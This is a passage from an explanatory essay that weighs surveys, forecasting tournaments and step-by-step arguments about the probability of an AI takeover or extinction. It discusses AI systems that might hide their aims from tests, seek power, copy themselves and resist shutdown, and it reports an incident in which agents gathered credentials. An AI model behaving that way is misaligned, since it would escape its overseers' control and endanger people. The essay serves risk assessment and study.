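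Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates: 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end and 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models also agreed more closely with each other. Kauk considers whether the models are starting to understand their own abilities, but the data can't distinguish this from newer models sharing more of their training text.

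People copy estimates too, though less thoroughly. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same well-known estimates, and some of the 59 safety leaders had read one another's memos before they answered. As more people consult chatbots, a researcher could ask one about the risk, be told 10%, and give a similar number in the next survey. Developers would then train the next models on that survey. The estimates could converge this way without anyone having learned anything about AI.

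### What the division is evidence of

Grace gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses. The first is that the surveys show that some people who work on AI do worry about extinction. People used to claim that none did, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Her second reason is that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or restrain a technology depends on a guess about its effects. The surveys also show that the profession as a whole doesn't expect disaster. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

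The surveys are a less reliable guide to the size of the risk. Grace and colleagues state that the participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and the poor record of earlier predictions about AI's arrival gives no reason to think that expertise in AI research brings skill at forecasting. Since the answers range from 0% to 70%, most of them must be far from the best estimate.

The answers have also changed surprisingly little in response to events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% again in 2022 and 2023, although between those two surveys ChatGPT appeared and the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. Researchers might have said about 5% whether or not the world was heading for a takeover, in which case their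 answer has a likelihood ratio close to one. That seems more likely than good news about safety cancelling out the bad news each time.

Dietterich doubts that many participants carried out a careful risk analysis before answering, and wants funders to support one. The surveys suggest it could start with the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which 35% of Field's sample agreed with. Engineers can test that claim, and finding out whether it's true would tell us more about the risk than asking another thousand researchers for an estimate.

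## Do skilled forecasters know better?

Knowing how AI works doesn't seem to make people good at predicting where it will lead, so perhaps we should ask skilled forecasters instead. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one six-year competition stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 looks more than a hundred times as far ahead.

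### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the tournament had four stages. Participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments. The institute gave prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

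Accurate forecasts of whether humanity will survive to 2100 are hard to reward, because nobody could collect a prize if humanity went extinct and few of the participants will be alive in 2100 even if it survives. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best.

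The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction here meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. (The 5% from the survey by Grace and colleagues isn't comparable, because it also covers permanent disempowerment.) Even so, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

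Four months of argument barely moved either group. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but think it makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since their forecasts wouldn't be tested for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. The first point is weak support for their explanation, because someone who expects the danger to arrive only with superintelligence would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. The second is a real mistake, but it concerns other participants' opinions rather than AI.

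Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of experts gave 0.24%. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts. Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal that the crowd is wrong, because it rewards people for guessing what the crowd thinks.

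Some participants doubted that the right people had taken part. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes one of them, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and met many superforecasters who considered recent progress in AI to be hype. The experts, on the other hand, may have been unusually inclined to worry about AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

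Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt he ought to defer to such a well-designed study, but only lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He joked that he was following the participants, who hadn't deferred to each other either.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

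| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. The same advances in language models probably explain all four, and if we count them as a single piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is only about three. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

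Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off.

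Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant didn't beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps with forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend, and a rule that nothing will change would be right every year until extinction happened.

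The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on these short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

This matters more than the scores because the reason to trust superforecasters about extinction is that their skill on short questions might carry over to long ones. If it did, we would expect the more accurate participants to lean towards whichever long-run view was closer to the truth. They leaned neither way, so their record gives us no reason to favour either 0.38% or 3%. Someone who quotes the lower figure because superforecasters are usually right is relying on a link that researchers looked for in the tournament data and didn't find.

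The link may still exist, since with only 38 questions, luck could hide a modest correlation, and few of those questions were about AI. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

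Perhaps the two sides disagreed because they hadn't talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly researchers who worked on safety or otherwise knew the subject well. The sceptics read background material on the risk and questioned specialists. Members of the two groups met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

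They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or to a tiny world economy, lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left people numerous and prosperous but powerless wouldn't count.

At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

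Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics knew the argument from instrumental convergence, and the concerned participants knew the argument that killing everyone is very hard. A person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, but more explanation would probably not have resolved such a large disagreement.

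### How to measure a crux

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then worked out the person's estimate for a no, since the two have to average out to the person's present view:

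P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

From these numbers they calculated two scores. "Value of information" measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. A dramatic event scores low if the person is almost sure it won't happen. "Value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer.

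A nearly perfect crux is possible in principle. The report gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about nearly everything.

The best crux in the real project was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models could, outside the laboratory, devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

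For this crux, the pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Blake would stay just below 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Their combined probability that METR will find the abilities is 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, or one point smaller than it was. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%.

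The crux is so weak because Blake and Yael disagree mainly about what would follow if AI had these abilities, rather than whether it will have them. A good crux, like Alice and Bob's, requires both people to draw the same conclusion from the answer.

Anyone who is nearly certain must expect to stay nearly certain, whether or not they are right, so the sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change their minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that evidence will soon raise her estimate to 1%. That possibility alone would contribute 0.2% to her present estimate, which is twice the figure she gave. To be consistent, she can give such a change at most a 10% chance.

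Both groups found it very informative whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would take more notice if superforecasters became more worried. Each group was waiting for its own authorities to change their minds, which makes sense if those people are good judges, but both groups could wait indefinitely.

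### What they disagreed about underneath

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that an outcome that needs many steps is improbable. They gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust a chain of reasoning. Much the same choice of reference class made a large difference to Freitas-Groff's estimates.

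The two groups also had different expectations about AI itself. The sceptics thought that only a small share of an AI's possible goals would give it a reason to kill everyone, that people in remote places would be hard to reach, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. The concerned participants thought that many different goals would lead an AI to take resources that people need, and that competition would make developers careless.

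The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median estimate was 2450, and the concerned participants' was 2045. The sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time, physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and people to choose not to use some of what they had built.

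The two groups came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would at some point cause extinction, halve the world's population or make human life miserable on average. They disagreed mostly about when this might happen. The median concerned participant put the chance at 35% before 2100 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the median sceptic put it at 7.6% and 20%.

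The tournament had produced a similar pattern. Hadshar reports that when participants assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3% and the experts put it at 7%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' for 2100 without the assumption, but only about twice as high for 2200 with it.

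So part of the dispute about this century is about how fast AI will advance, and the evidence since 2022 has favoured the concerned side on that point. The sceptics should raise their estimates of the risk, but perhaps not by much. Superforecasters put the risk at 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI within the century. The two sides' agreement about the next thousand years is also weaker than it looks, because it covers outcomes much milder than extinction and nobody has a record of forecasting over such a period.

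### The cruxes in late 2026

The METR question has four years left, and METR's published findings so far point towards a no. METR says agents can't yet withstand a determined effort to shut them down, so they would fail the third part of the test. The second part has looked easier to meet since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gathered access and credentials during the Hugging Face incident.

The July incident may already have settled a different crux. Participants had estimated the chance that, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an AI system costing at least $10 million because the system had sought power, for example by hacking or taking a large amount of computing power. The median sceptic gave this 5% and the median concerned participant 30%. OpenAI locked the main model away after the incident. Whether this counts is debatable, since the company had told its agents to hack. If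 it counts, the participants' 2023 forecasts imply that the median sceptic should now put the risk from AI at 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%. Both would be more worried than before, and their estimates would be slightly further apart.

### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can show how opinions change as AI does. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. Wave 8, presented in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat an earlier question, on AI's effect on society by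 2040.

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered major harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely respondents thought it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, or roughly 16% to 18% overall. Geoffrey Hinton makes a much bolder forecast, expecting an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027.

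The superforecasters were the more worried group this time. Setting these answers beside those from 2022 shows how the order reverses as the outcome gets worse:

| AI causes, by 2050 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage (2026) | 62% | 70% |
| The deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years (2022) | 5% | 0.73% |
| Extinction (2022) | 1.1% | 0.03% |

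The two sets of answers come from different panels four years apart, but the pattern is too large for those differences to explain fully. Both groups could base their estimates of the first outcome on past cases, because industrial accidents, power cuts and cyberattacks have happened many times. The last outcome has no past cases, and the experts' estimate for it is nearly 40 times the superforecasters'.

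The outcomes also differ in kind. A faulty program that caused a fatal train crash could meet the first description without anyone losing control of AI, and people could investigate the crash and fix the program. Extinction would require every attempt at recovery to fail. A 62% or 70% forecast of major harm therefore shouldn't be quoted as a milder forecast of takeover.

Wave 9 also covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's 23% forecast for rapid progress can't be used to weight these figures into a single estimate. The institute at first reported it as the chance experts gave rapid progress, but corrected its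 wording after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

A superforecaster who held both median views, 70% for a major harm and 0.38% for extinction by 2100, could raise the extinction estimate to no more than about 0.54% if the harm occurred. When someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, their credence in extinction can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, even if they thought extinction could not happen without that event. Many people will nonetheless take such a harm as a sign that extinction is coming.

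## Can a step-by-step argument settle it, for safety or for doom?

Surveys and tournaments mostly ask people for a single probability for the whole question. Another method is to split the question into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and combine those estimates into an answer. A reader who dislikes the result can then look for the step that led to it. But people can reach very different answers by splitting the question differently.

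### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming the claims before it were true.

| Claim | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, very capable AI agents that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
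| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

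The third and fifth claims lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks that developers may be able to train away any power-seeking they can observe, and that tests should expose many problems before release. But a system might hide its aims, or be so profitable that a company uses it anyway. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements.

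Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from late 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's whole future, this time without a date.

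Companies already sell capable agents, so someone might now treat Carlsmith's first two claims as true. Multiplying his other four figures then gives 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%, without any new pessimism about alignment.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four barriers that could stop AI from destroying humanity. Extremely powerful AI may be too hard to build, or humanity may ban it. If people do build it, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that aims to. Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

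| Chance that each barrier fails, once the earlier ones have | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% |

The failure rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nine, but the results differ by a factor of 6,561, because each result multiplies four failure rates together. Two people who disagree moderately about each barrier can therefore disagree enormously about the result.

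Cappelen and colleagues use the method to show how much confidence a low estimate requires. Suppose someone is 80% sure that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the chance of destruction under 5%, this person must also be at least 75% sure that good goals or oversight would save humanity in the remaining cases. They conclude that optimists need to justify their view as much as pessimists do.

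Their figures don't apply directly to this century because they cover a few thousand years. They also count it as survival if AI takes political control but leaves people free in their personal lives, which would still be an AI takeover.

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the list of barriers may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman systems with conflicting goals might keep one another in check, much as no single person today can overpower everyone else. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate of the risk too high. An argument like Carlsmith's leaves out some ways to be destroyed, so its estimate is too low. Dung suggests using the first method as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound.

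In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. There could always be another reason, but it would be odd if the real one wasn't on the list. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people skip parties but have no experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence. Dung's bounds are also limited, because they correct only for missing possibilities. Carlsmith's 5% isn't a lower bound for someone who thinks his 40% for the third claim should be 2%.

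### Barriers that fail together

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the 6.25% that comes from giving each of four barriers an even chance overlooks how the barriers depend on one another, even if it looks like the natural answer for someone who knows nothing about them. During the Covid pandemic, people could wash their hands whether or not their government had closed the border. But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned.

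If half of oversight's chance of success comes from such methods, that chance falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, because the methods no longer work. The chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, one and a half times the original figure. Grossi then supposes that a third of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban. Without either, oversight's chance of success is one in six, and the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

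Grossi is right that someone who accepts these links can't also keep 6.25%. But ignorance alone doesn't imply 10.4%. Grossi also shows that adding a fifth barrier for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, again with an even chance, would cut 6.25% to about 3.1%. So someone who says they know nothing could arrive at 3%, 6% or 10%, depending on how they draw up the list of barriers.

One barrier can also undermine another in less obvious ways. Grossi describes a ban that dries up funding for research and then fails, leaving people with outdated methods of controlling AI. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

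A shared cause can matter even more than such links. Suppose four barriers each fail 10% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard, and you consider both equally likely. The chance that all four fail is 0.01% if the problem is easy and 66% if it is hard, which averages to about 33%. Each barrier has a 50% chance of failing overall, but multiplying those four chances gives only 6.25%, because it ignores what each failure tells you about the others. When the first barrier fails, you learn that the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. If the failures continue, the chance rises to 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth.

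Two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment is difficult and that systems will seek power, have a shared cause of this kind. Thorstad notes that the leading arguments for these premises both appeal to instrumental convergence. Evidence for or against instrumental convergence should therefore move credence in both premises in the same direction.

### Too many steps, or too many routes

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver had multiplied the chances as if the stages were independent, but a candidate who survives the first three is more likely to survive the rest.

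Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, divides it into three parts. When people estimate the probability of a stage, they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that the outcome can come about in other ways. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable, as when ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

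Harms accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of all three. The blogger's 2.6% for doom from misaligned AI, which is far below most experts' estimates, comes from five stages:

1. People build superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
3. Better methods fail too (30%).
4. People don't shut the systems down after a near miss (40%).
5. AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

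The result depends heavily on how much the second stage changes the estimates for the next two. If ordinary training failed, alignment would probably be harder than the blogger now expects, and people would have less time to find something better. Raising the third figure to 70% and the fourth to 60% brings the total to about 9%.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did take the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. This is a fair defence of the method, because some events really do require many things to go wrong, and naming a fallacy doesn't show that anyone has committed it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks that when splitting up a question produces a low number, the method may be biased, or the event may really require many things to go wrong. He says his social circle expects him to consider only the first explanation,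 and he is uneasy about doing so.

People make the opposite error when they list routes to disaster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide the ways AI could lead to everyone's death into five types, according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or no one intends it. They observe that humanity must prevent all five to survive, and they present each as avoidable.

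The observation is true by definition, but it can easily make doom seem likely. If there are five independent routes and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 67%. Someone who then splits each route in two and gives all ten a 20% chance gets 89%, although nothing about the world has changed. Each half of a split route should have a lower probability than the whole. The routes also share causes and defences, so if one is prevented, the others are more likely to be prevented too.

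A person can check for both errors by asking the question in another form. Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as an argument for survival and got about 95%. He admits this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises and had tried to make the figures agree.

### A range for every step

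Few people can say whether a premise deserves 40% or 60%, so it seems more honest to give a range. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* by collecting people's estimates for the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's and combining them into many artificial forecasts. About a third of these put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 1%, while about 8% put it above 35%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, and he argued that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

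A smaller example shows that the low numbers arise because one unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one gives a risk of 72.9%, three give 8.1%, three give 0.9%, and one gives 0.1%. The average is 12.5%, the same as if every step had a probability of 50%, yet the risk is below 1% in half of the combinations.

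Critics of the essay objected to how Bates averaged the forecasts. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the forecasts' odds together and taking a root, so very low forecasts lower it a lot. The ordinary average was 9.65%.

To see which average to use, imagine a game in which a coin toss before each round decides whether your chance of winning is 1% or 49%. Over many rounds you would win 25% of the time, which is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you would gain $5 a round on average, but if you believed the 9%, you would refuse to play. The critics are therefore right that someone who doesn't know which world they live in should act on the ordinary average, which is six times Bates's headline figure and close to Carlsmith's revised one.

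Bates answers that any average is misleading, just as the average number of legs, 1.97, is a misleading guide to buying trousers. On this view, funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and that advice is sensible whichever average is right.

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is weaker, because it depends on how the argument's steps combine. If the three steps in the small example were instead separate routes to catastrophe, each sufficient on its own, the risk would be above 99% in half of the combinations. Bates acknowledges that the results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure.

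### The case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reject figures like Carlsmith's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He and Yudkowsky make their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally for any superintelligence that people build with anything like present methods.

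They begin by noting that good behaviour in training can come from many goals, so an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may not care about red barns. They mainly compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up, in the same way, wanting strange things that nobody chose.

They argue that hardly any of those things would go best with humans still around. A superintelligence would want to remove humans, for the reasons behind instrumental convergence and to stop them building a rival, and its greater abilities would let it win. People usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures, but they couldn't do that here, because the first real test would come when the AI was already able to defeat them.

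Companies hope to prevent this by training models on human approval. Harms replies that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery. An AI trained this way learns what people like to hear, which can differ from what is true or good for them.

The book's main claim is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "an easy call" that superintelligence built this way would kill everyone, but they don't think it is easy to predict whether or when anyone will build it. Lawfare's review notes that they spend little time on how soon it could arrive. They want governments to stop its development until researchers have better methods. Someone who expects a ban or slow progress could accept their whole argument and still give a low probability of doom this century.

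### Objections to near-certainty

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers vague theory and parables where it needs evidence. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Harms defends the parables as a way to give newcomers an intuition for arguments the book also states plainly. But the comparison with evolution needs a further argument to support near-certainty, because developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no aims and couldn't inspect its results.

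Sempere, who puts the chance of doom at about 10%, has a more general objection to estimates of 80% or more. He thinks people hear a biased selection of arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, and no comparable group has worked as hard on the case against. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk is one in a million will usually work on something else rather than spend a career refuting it. The same thing happens in religion and politics, where committed believers know every standard objection and have an answer ready.

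If Sempere is right, the fact that people who argue for doom win most debates is weak evidence for it, since they would probably win whether or not they were right. His argument doesn't make any of their premises false. It is also weaker now than when he wrote, because the warnings have attracted wealthy and motivated opponents, such as Jensen Huang.

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. His example is the argument for a tax on the value of land, in which every step seems sound but one concept doesn't quite fit the world. In theory, the tax does no economic harm, because nobody can make more or less land in response. But officials have to measure the value of a site without its buildings, and their errors can cause the harm that the theory ruled out.

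He thinks many ideas about dangerous AI have this weakness. Researchers developed them before language models existed, with idealised agents in mind that pursue one fixed goal as efficiently as possible. Some may not apply to present systems. Self-improvement, which he lists among the doubtful ideas, looks less doubtful now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. There is still little sign that models have a single fixed goal.

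Small doubts add up over a long argument. If each of five steps is 95% likely given the ones before it, a conclusion that depends on all five is only 77% likely. To reach 95% with five steps, a person would need to be about 99% sure of each one. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that there are several routes to doom, so if one fails, another will probably lead there. But most of those routes assume that training will produce goals incompatible with human survival, and if that assumption is wrong, the case for each of them is weaker.

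Harms thinks anyone who becomes as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short book is making a mistake. He explains that their confidence comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. That experience is evidence, but outsiders can't fully examine it, and it is weak evidence about whether the problem is nearly impossible or just very hard. Carlsmith also spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could, and concluded that it amounts to getting lucky or having AI solve the problem for us. He became more pessimistic, but not nearly certain of doom.

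### Does ignorance count against both sides?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the fact that nobody understands what goals a trained AI has. A critic can reply that if we don't understand the AI, we can't be sure whether it will kill us.

They reply that people can be confident about an outcome without knowing the details. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story of Sable "isn't a prediction", because a few plausible choices soon add up to a story that is unlikely as a whole, and they are sure only of how it ends. The reply is sound in principle. We can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will melt without knowing where each molecule will go, because nearly every path the molecules could take leads to water.

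So the argument depends on whether nearly every path from present methods leads to human death. If humanity survives only when an AI's goals are almost exactly right, our ignorance is a reason to expect disaster, just as a rocket designed by people who don't understand rockets will probably explode. If many different goals would leave people alive, ignorance gives much less reason for alarm. Redwood Research suggests that even a very weak motive to spare humans might be enough, which would make the range of safe goals much wider. Nobody has measured that range, so although the pessimists' argument doesn't require knowing what an AI will do, their confidence in it isn't justified.

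The same doubt applies to confident optimists. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 95% chance of doom, an optimist's implies 0.1%, and each is 80% sure their own argument is sound. If their argument turned out to be unsound, each would put the chance at 10%. The pessimist's overall credence in doom should then be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. The optimist's should be about 2.1%, about 21 times what their argument implied.

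The 10% fallback matters much more to the optimist. If both used 1% instead, the pessimist's estimate would be 76%, but the optimist's would be only 0.28%. A very low estimate therefore depends mostly on what a person would believe if their argument failed, which can't be worked out from the argument itself.

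## Can a probability express this much ignorance?

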